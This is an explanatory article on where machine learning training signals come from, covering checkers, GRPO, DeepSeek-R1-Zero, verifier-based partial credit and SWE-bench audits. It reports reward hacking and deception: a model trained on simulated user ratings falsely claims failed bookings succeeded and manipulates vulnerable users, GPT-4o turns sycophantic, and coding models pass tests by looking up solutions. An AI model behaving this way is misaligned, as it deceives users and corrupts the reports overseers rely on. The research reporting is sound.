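# Automatic and Human Training Signals in Machine Learning, and Tasks That Have Neither

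## Where training signals come from: three classes of task

A training signal is the information a machine learning system receives about how good its output was. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes those numbers step by step so that the outputs improve, and the training signal defines "improve" in a form a computer can use. Most theorists assume the signal is given and study how to learn from it. In practice the signal "has to come from somewhere", as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) put it. A system cannot learn a task without a signal, and may learn something nobody intended if the signal is wrong.

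### Labels and rewards

Training signals come in two common forms. In supervised learning, the signal is a label, the correct output for a given input. For example, a system that reads handwritten digits trains on images, each paired with the digit it shows. The model predicts a digit, and the training procedure measures how far the prediction is from the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The goal is for the model to classify new images correctly too.

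In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward, a number that rates an attempt without showing what a better attempt would have looked like. The model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the usual formula for language models:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

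Here $q$ is a question drawn from a collection $D$, $o$ is an answer from the model $\pi_\theta$, $r(o)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Training searches for the parameters that maximize the average reward $J$. The formula does not specify who or what computes $r$.

To write a label, a person or program must be able to produce the right answer, whereas giving a reward only requires the ability to recognise a good one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Large language models learn from both labels and rewards. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it turns a base model into a version of ChatGPT through supervised learning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement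 learning with rewards from several sources.

### The six cells

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal can come from. Some tasks have an automatic signal ("algorithmic" in the paper), which a program computes without a person looking at the attempt. Others have a human signal, which people provide by demonstrating the task for the model to imitate or by judging the model's attempts. The remaining tasks are "beyond human scale", and neither programs nor people can supply a useful signal for them. These tasks are the reason for the paper's main proposal, iterated amplification, which is a way of building a signal for a large task out of smaller ones. The paper gives an example for each of the six combinations of the three classes with the two forms of learning.

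| | Automatic signal | Human signal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised learning** | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Learning data structures means training a model to reproduce what an ordinary algorithm already does. In one of the paper's experiments, the model is given a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links and must find the distance from one point to another. A standard program can compute these distances, so it can supply as many labels as the training needs. Supervised learning took tens of millions of examples to master the tasks in these experiments, a number that Christiano and colleagues call prohibitive if an outside expert had to supply them. Researchers don't need a neural network to find these distances, but they use such tasks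 because the experiments are easy to run and the results are easy to check.

Image classification is the classic example of a task with a human training signal. People recognise a cat or a digit at a glance but cannot write down the rule they use, so they label pictures one by one. The paper counts this as a demonstration because the labeller performs the same task that the model has to learn.

In games, the rules define the reward, so a program can score a finished game of Go and pass the result to the model. No rules define good driving, which is presumably why the paper puts "well" in quotation marks. A program can log collisions and journey times, but a passenger can also tell whether the car braked too late or cut in on a cyclist. People can drive the car as a demonstration, or they can judge the model's driving, and a second model can learn to predict the reward from their judgements.

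The last column includes long-term predictions, whose correct labels do not exist yet when the model needs them. Christiano and colleagues use transit systems as an example and find problems with both obvious sources of training signal. A model could imitate human judgements of competing designs, but those judgements "may be very far from optimal". It could also learn from how real transit systems turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. The paper's other examples are economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network.

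According to the paper, most machine learning in 2018 fell into two of the cells, supervised learning from human labels and reinforcement learning from a scripted reward, with some work on learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning from human judgement was only beginning, and no general method existed for the last column. Both kinds of reinforcement learning have since become standard ways to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from rules that compare the model's answer with a reference answer.

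### Source and difficulty

A task's column depends on where its training signal comes from, not on how hard the task is. Go is extremely difficult to play well, but it is in the first column because a program can determine who won. Recognising a handwritten digit is in the second, though most adults find it trivial. Wei gives the more extreme example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. People do not know the best possible answer, but a program can measure any candidate immediately. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score best, has worked on this problem. Conversely, anyone can invent a diet in a few seconds (Wei's is bison and broccoli), but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

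A task's class can also change. Without an answer key, judging an attempt at a competition mathematics problem requires someone who knows the subject to follow the argument. Once somebody has written a key, a program can compare the final answer with it, and the task has an automatic signal. Test cases do the same for programming, replacing the tedious work of reading code to see whether it is correct with a quick run against a good set of tests. A program that scores attempts in this way is a checker. Wei describes writing keys and tests as research done in advance. Sometimes this preparation automates only part of the checking. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many answers, but someone would have to look into the obscure ones by hand.

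So an automatic signal can depend on a good deal of human work. A person does this work once, before training, and the program then applies it to any number of attempts. The supply of such work limits what developers can train this way. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) names the scarcity of data with checkable answers as the main constraint on RLVR. A checker that compares only final answers also gives full reward to a model that reaches the right number by a wrong argument.

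### Next-word prediction, a mixed case

One very common signal fits neither of the first two columns cleanly. Language models begin their training with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. According to *RLP* (2025), this remains the dominant objective for that stage, known as pretraining. The model reads a text from the start and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then maximises

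$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1};\, \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really stands at position $t$. Suppose a text reads "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with "size". A model that gave "size" a probability of one half scores about −0.7 at that position, and one that gave it one in a hundred scores about −4.6. A perfect score is zero.

A program scores these predictions from the text alone, without human review. In that sense the signal is automatic, and it is available for any text. But people wrote most of the text, so the next word is usually a demonstration of how a person continued a sentence, and the model learns to continue sentences the same way. Papers differ on what to call this. Dong and colleagues use the term "self-supervised" because the labels come from the data itself, while *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*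 (2025) classifies the same procedure as supervised learning.

The same text can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues had a model reason in writing before predicting the next token, and gave it a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text exactly and 0 if it did not. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. On held-out text from the same collection, it predicted 45.1% of tokens correctly on the easiest of three test sets and 23.8% on the hardest, compared with 41.6% and 20.4% for the starting model when it predicted directly. The test used only 200 samples, all of them mathematical, so these gains are weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

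Next-token prediction measures agreement with the text, so if the author made a mistake, the model scores best by predicting the mistake. The text may also leave out what a learner most needs. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* gives the example of passages that state a mathematical problem and its answer but skip the steps between them. Although the scoring is automatic, the training signal still comes from human writing and is limited by what people have written down.

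### Proxies and Goodhart's law

When a task has no accurate signal, developers usually train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to go along with the goal. The danger of doing this is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction. Suppose the goal is a system that benefits society in the long term. Nobody can measure that during training, but users can report how satisfied they are, and the system has probably helped the users who are generally satisfied with it. This correlation holds for systems that haven't been trained to raise satisfaction ratings. Reinforcement learning, however, reinforces anything that raises the ratings, including keeping up false appearances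 and manipulating users. Once the model finds such methods, its ratings rise without any added benefit to society.

In 2018 this was a thought experiment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested it by further training a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In a setting modelled on therapy, the researchers made only 2% of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model identified these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes,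 while behaving normally with everyone else.

The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, and they concede that it does not represent real users in every setting. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people rate answers this way, which is a modest assumption.

A milder version happened in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. User approval was also part of the testing before release. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like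 it, and OpenAI went ahead although some of its expert testers felt that something was off.

### Scalable, faithful, robust

Signals from the same kind of source can differ in quality. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) proposes three properties for judging how good a signal is. The paper, by the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, is about training models to write software, but the properties apply to signals of any kind.

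- A signal is **scalable** if developers can produce it cheaply in the quantities that training requires.
- It is **faithful** if it tracks the real goal and not some narrow stand-in for it.
- It is **robust** if it stays faithful on unusual or hostile inputs, and under pressure from a model that is training to score well on it.

A proxy can be faithful without being robust, though the two properties are easily confused. User satisfaction, for example, may track real benefit fairly well among systems that nobody has optimised for it, but satisfaction and benefit diverge when a system is trained to increase satisfaction. A developer who checks a proxy only before training starts has therefore checked its faithfulness and learned little about its robustness.

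The Qwen Team claims that most existing signals have two of the properties but lack the third. Software tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but models learn to exploit them as they grow stronger. Review by human experts is faithful and robust, but far too expensive to apply millions of times. The team presents this as a rough classification, not a measurement. Tests are only relatively robust because, as the same paper documents, some coding models passed them by looking up the published solution.

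*The Verification Horizon* goes further and argues that every checker is only a proxy for what a person intends, so no checker can be perfect. This is plausible for software, because users often discover what they wanted only when they see a program that lacks it. It does not apply to Go, where the goal is to win under the rules and the score records exactly that. Go is therefore one of the few tasks whose signal has all three properties.

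The paper describes users as the most faithful judges of all, and relatively robust ones, which seems to contradict the experiments with simulated users. Much of the difference comes from who the users were. The Qwen Team collected its feedback from senior software engineers at its own company, who were using a coding assistant for their daily work and would soon notice if the code failed. The simulated customers in the booking experiment could not see that the tool had failed. User feedback is most useful when users can tell whether the job was done.

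## How a program scores an attempt and how a model learns from the score

Developers use five main kinds of checker. Most return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Checker | What goes in | What the program computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game result | A finished game | Who won under the rules | Win, loss or draw |
| Answer key | The model's final answer and a reference answer | Whether the two match | 1 or 0 |
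| Unit tests | The model's code and a set of test cases | Whether the code gives the expected results when it runs | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| Formal proof checker | A program, a statement of what it must do, and a proof | Whether the proof holds for every possible input | Acceptance, or a list of what remains unproved |
| Final-state inspection | A simulated computer after the model has finished | Whether files and settings are as the task required | 1 or 0 |

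A game of Go can last more than two hundred moves, but it gets a single result, and that result does not show which moves were good. A long mathematical solution that ends in a wrong answer poses the same problem.

To score an attempt against an answer key, the program must first find the answer in the model's text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek required the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could extract it. The reference answer might be a number, an expression or an equation, and the same answer can take several forms, such as $x(x+1)$ and $x^2+x$. When DeepSeek filtered solutions for a later stage of training, it used SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to compare answers. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the program only has to match an option. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs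 because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses unit tests to train a model. The model gets a codebase with some functionality missing and a description of what the missing part must do. When it finishes, the grading program runs tests that the model has never had access to. For a command-line tool, the tests check the output of each command. For a library, they check returned values, or make several calls in a row and check what has changed. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, so code can pass them and still fail on other inputs.

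A program verifier is a formal proof checker for software. It checks whether a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee, on every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that looks for a number $x$ in a list. Its specification says that the returned position lies between zero and the length of the list, that the item there equals $x$ if the position is less than the length, and that no earlier item equals $x$. The verifier breaks the proof into small logical statements, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. The solver usually needs hints, called proof annotations, such as a fact that stays true every time a loop repeats. Acceptance guarantees only what the specification states, so a useless program can pass if the specification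 is careless.

### Inspecting a simulated computer

Some models operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. *UI-Mate* (2026), by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes how to score them. A program inspects the machine after the attempt, because the record of clicks is not enough to determine whether the model completed the task. Depending on the application, the evidence may be in a document, a settings profile, a database or the operating system itself.

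Each task has its own checking program, and the team requires every one to satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where $R$ is the checker, $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the computer at the start and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a reference state in which the task is complete. If the start state scored 1, the model would earn a reward for doing nothing. If the reference state scored 0, even a correct solution would fail. Ye and colleagues apply the same rule to code. They run the tests in six fresh copies of the environment, two with the missing code still missing and four with the original code restored, and keep the task only if the first pair fails and all four restored copies pass.

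The rule catches broken tasks, but a checker can satisfy it and still score every state between the two incorrectly. The Tencent team therefore also tests each checker on a plausible but incorrect result, which it should reject, and on a correct result reached in a different way from the reference, which it should accept. For a task to save a revised report as a PDF, a good incorrect result would be a PDF of the unrevised report.

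### Group relative policy optimisation

To determine how much to change the model, the training procedure needs both the score and a baseline, which is an estimate of how well the model would ordinarily do. A pass is worth reinforcing much more strongly on a question the model nearly always fails than on an easy one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second model to predict the reward from a partly written answer. This second model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the reward is also difficult, because a model that reasons at length may later correct what it wrote at the beginning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the second model and uses the scores of the first model's other attempts at the same question as the baseline. That paper scored attempts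 with a reward model, but the following procedure uses a checker.

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one question.
2. The checker scores each attempt, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make attempts with positive results more likely and attempts with negative results less likely.

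The normalised score from step 3 is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each fail has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58, so the two passes together weigh as much as the six fails. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, even if the token belongs to a mistaken step in a solution that came out right. The method relies on many attempts to average this out, since good steps should appear in passes more often than in fails.

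If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the checker's scores. This happens often on hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no passes. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, still has a 53% chance. The Tencent team discards groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. Before training, Ye and colleagues select only tasks that a strong model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

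Step 4 maximises the following objective, as *DeepSeek-R1* gives it:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$, which starts at 1, is the probability of attempt $o_i$ under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising the ratio improves the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip function limits how much the objective can improve this way in one round. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for instance, once a passing attempt has become 20% more likely, making it even more likely no longer improves the objective. DeepSeek found that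 a low limit discarded the learning signal from many tokens and a high one could make training unstable. It set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very permissive limit, for the first reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model.

The last term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. It is zero when the two agree, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek later used 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which let the model move far from where it started over a long run.

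Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the weight of questions on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single pass among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, while each of four passes among eight has +1. One proposal is to drop the division, which would reduce these advantages to +0.875 and +0.5. But this would give less weight to a rare success on a hard question, which may be what the model most needs to learn from.

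*UI-Mate* omits the division and corrects for the different lengths of passed and failed attempts. Failed attempts at a computer task often take more turns because the model keeps trying, and every turn carries the attempt's advantage. Suppose one attempt passes in 10 turns and scores 1, and another fails in 30 turns and scores 0. With an ordinary mean of 0.5, the pass contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the fail contributes 30 × −0.5 = −15, so the failure outweighs the pass. The Tencent team instead weights the mean by turns, which gives 0.25. The pass then contributes 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 and the fail contributes 30 × −0.25 = −7.5.

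### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Training with GRPO and answer keys became widely known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of supervised training on worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. It started with a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters and used a short template that asked for the reasoning and then the answer, each between set markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following the format, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

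Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million scored attempts, far more than human experts could have marked. DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above that of the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

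The model's answers also grew longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens. The model increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Nobody had written a reward for any of this. A model that catches its own errors gets more answers right, so rewarding answers that matched the key was enough to reinforce the habit.

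DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-reasoning. To make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company added supervised training on readable examples and further reinforcement learning that included reward models for helpfulness and safety. AIME accuracy barely changed, at 79.8%, but the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 53.6 for R1-Zero to 92.3. Training with the checkers had already produced most of the mathematical skill, and the other signals improved general conversation.

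### Partial credit from a program verifier

Ma and colleagues address the case where every attempt in a group fails. Writing a program together with a proof that it is correct is difficult, and pass-or-fail scoring gives the same score to a proof that lacks one step and a program that does not compile. They instead base the reward on the verifier's list of unproved obligations.

They sort obligations into categories, such as what must be true when the program ends and whether it stays within the bounds of its lists. The basic score is a weighted average of the share proved in each category:

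$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of obligations in category $c$, $e_c$ is the number of failures the verifier reports, and $w_c$ is the category's weight. For example, a task might have three conditions on the final result (category weight 1) and two safety conditions (category weight 0.5). A program that meets two of the three result conditions and both safety conditions scores (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 = 0.78. The researchers count the obligations before the model begins, so the model cannot raise its score by giving itself less to prove.

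A program that verifies completely earns 2 extra points. A separate audit subtracts 1 point if the model has altered the specification and 3 if it has told the verifier to assume something it should have proved. As a result, a partial proof of the original problem always ranks above a proof of an easier one.

The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors and revise its program. A second model, which the researchers trained only to write proof annotations and then froze, also tries to complete each proof. The main model receives the better of the two scores. GRPO then compares complete episodes on the same task, eight at a time for the largest model.

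That model had 35 billion parameters. On DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny, it produced a verified program for 66.1% of the held-out tasks before training and 93.5% after. With a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, and otherwise identical settings, it reached only 71.0%. Supervised training on the collection's own solutions lowered the model's score from 66.1% to 53.2%. Without the frozen helper, the main method still reached 88.7%.

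The 93.5% is somewhat inflated because the researchers saved the model at several points in training and reported the version that scored best on the same held-out tasks used to measure it. They chose the versions for the other methods in the same way, so the 22.5-point lead over the pass-or-fail reward is more trustworthy than the absolute figure. The lead also depends on the task. When the model received a working program and only had to supply the annotations, partial credit led by just 1.5 points, with 76.7% against 75.2% for pass-or-fail.

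### Whether the training adds ability

These results show that trained models succeed more often, but not whether they can solve problems they couldn't solve before. A pretrained model may already produce the right solution once in a hundred tries, and training could only make it produce that solution more often.

Researchers investigate this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early result, in which reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the most common of several answers but did not raise pass@k. The researchers concluded that training seemed to make the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. They suggested that their narrow choice of questions and simple way of sampling answers might be part of the reason.

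*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested the idea across several families of models, training algorithms and types of task, including mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when $k$ was small, but worse when $k$ was large. The paper also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. It concludes that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could go beyond that limit.

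The curves can cross when training makes a model more reliable but less varied. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

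*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported gains from rewards assigned at random. A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so these gains must have come from something the model could already do. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the checker taught the model anything. A better test compares two runs that differ only in their rewards. Ma and colleagues did this, and the gap between 71.0% and 93.5% is good evidence that the content of the reward mattered in that case.

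Pass@k is also imperfect when answers are short numbers, because a model can eventually hit the right one by luck. Someone guessing at random among a thousand answers has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Luck explains much less on programming tasks, which the 2025 paper also included, because a solution has to pass tests.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if it follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems. The order could matter because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Practice on easier problems might raise its chances until an occasional attempt succeeds, and the model can then learn from the harder problem too. The 2025 result may therefore reflect how models were trained at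 the time rather than a permanent limit.

DeepSeek's account fits the more cautious reading of R1-Zero. The base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and on some web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this training enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen.

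How much the dispute matters in practice depends on whether a checker is available when someone uses the model. A programmer with a checker could let a base model try 256 times and keep the attempt that passes. A student with a new mathematics problem has no answer key, which the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* describes as outside information that developers have only for their training problems. Without a key, one correct answer among 256 attempts is of little use to the student. A model that is usually right the first time is a real improvement for the student, even if the base model could already find every solution given enough attempts.

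### What people still supply

DeepSeek concluded that the key requirements were hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation was not essential. But people had prepared much of the material its checkers relied on. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, it used 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems, all with answers that a program could check. It also used 17,000 programming competition problems and 8,000 real bugs with their tests. Many of the mathematics problems came from examinations and competitions, whose organisers had written the answers for other purposes.

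Missing tests are hard to replace. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that do not publish their test cases, so it had a language model write candidates. To select the good ones, it ran programs that people had written and submitted to the sites. It used correct submissions to find test cases with the wrong expected output, and incorrect submissions to find test cases that could catch mistakes.

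Ye and colleagues automate more of the process. Their software agents remove a working feature from an open-source project, write a description of it and build tests by running the original code to see what it does. This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. The team trained MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, on these tasks. Its success rate on DeepSWE, a separate test of software repair, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. No one had to write tests or descriptions for these tasks, but the method depends on working software that programmers have already written.

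Task quality mattered more than the number of tasks. A random 3,000 of the finished tasks gave better results on three benchmarks than about 8,000 that had not been cleaned and filtered. The filtering included using agents to search each environment for leftover copies of the solution and checking whether the tests matched the written description.

Developers must also build environments carefully. To train a model to use a computer, they must supply applications, files, a starting state and a way to check the end state. The Tencent team found that files written by a language model tended to be shorter and more uniform than real ones, which made tasks unrealistically easy, so it collected real documents, spreadsheets and presentations where it could. Running an environment also takes time. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took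 so long, and R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's previous model.

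## When the automatic score is wrong

A checker can score a wrong attempt as right (a false pass) or a right attempt as wrong (a false fail). The training procedure has no other information about the attempt, so it uses the score as if it were correct.

A false pass rewards the model for everything it did, including the mistake. Under GRPO, a false pass gets the same advantage as a true pass. A false fail pushes the model away from a good solution. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, but the checker rejects one of them. Both should have had an advantage of +1.73. Instead, the accepted attempt gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts. If the checker rejects both, the model learns nothing from the question.

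When a checker rejects correct answers at random, it mostly just slows training, because other correct attempts still pass. Always rejecting one kind of correct solution does more harm, because the model learns to avoid that kind.

### How many rewarded attempts are wrong

The damage from false passes depends on how often the model succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right, $f$ the share of wrong attempts that pass, and $s$ the share of right attempts that pass. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is then

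$$W = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + s\,p}$$

A checker that passes a small share of wrong attempts can be usable on easy questions but mostly misleading on hard ones. Suppose it passes every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones, and a model makes 1,000 attempts. If 10% are right, the checker passes those 100 and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 31% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If only 1% are right, it passes 10 right attempts and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the checker also rejects half of the right attempts, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong in the first case rises from 31% to 47%.

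Training can then amplify the error. Suppose the wrong attempts that pass all use the same shortcut, and training makes every passing attempt more likely by the same factor until no failing attempts remain. In the 1% case, the model ends with a perfect score but is still wrong 83% of the time. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training with checkers on one or a few graphics processors, even mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

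### The SWE-bench audits

The best-documented checker errors come from SWE-bench, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks, for comparing coding models. Its tasks are problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others that the rest of the software still works. Developers also build training tasks from bugs and their tests, as DeepSeek did for R1, so the same errors can enter a training signal.

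OpenAI knew that some of the original tests were faulty, so in 2024 it had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%). The tests for 49 of these required particular implementation details, the tests for another 26 checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned, and the other seven problems had various faults.

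One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared only in the original programmer's solution. A model could solve the problem completely and still fail, because the tests would not load if its function had another name. Another task came from a repair that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. Models often failed it because they fixed only the bug in the task description, while the tests checked all three.

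The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the 500 would be faulty. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject correct code than tests that accept bad code, because a problem is easier to pass when its tests accept bad code, and so less likely to be selected.

Some models nevertheless passed tests that nobody could reasonably have satisfied from the description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the real project had added this parameter in about version 4.1, so the model had evidently memorized some of the project's history. OpenAI then got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and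 Gemini 3 Flash each to reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A test that requires an unstated detail can therefore withhold reward from correct solutions while passing attempts that guess or remember the detail, so training on it would reward memory.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter checked the descriptions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks and flagged 286. Software agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken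 tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which could be too low because neither review covered tasks that the filter had missed.

This audit also looked for false passes. Engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was weak tests, which an incomplete solution could pass. The figure in the agents' review was 4.1%. So automatic auditing seems worst at finding the fault that matters most for training.

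The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a model only 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Those passes are poor evidence of skill, whether they came from weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Tests can work as intended and still leave out much of what users want. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed all the programmers' tests in 38% of runs. The researchers then read 15 of the model's submissions in full and judged that none was ready for the project to use.

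Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one did not do its main job correctly despite passing. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. METR's staff made these judgements on a very small sample, and the projects have unusually strict standards.

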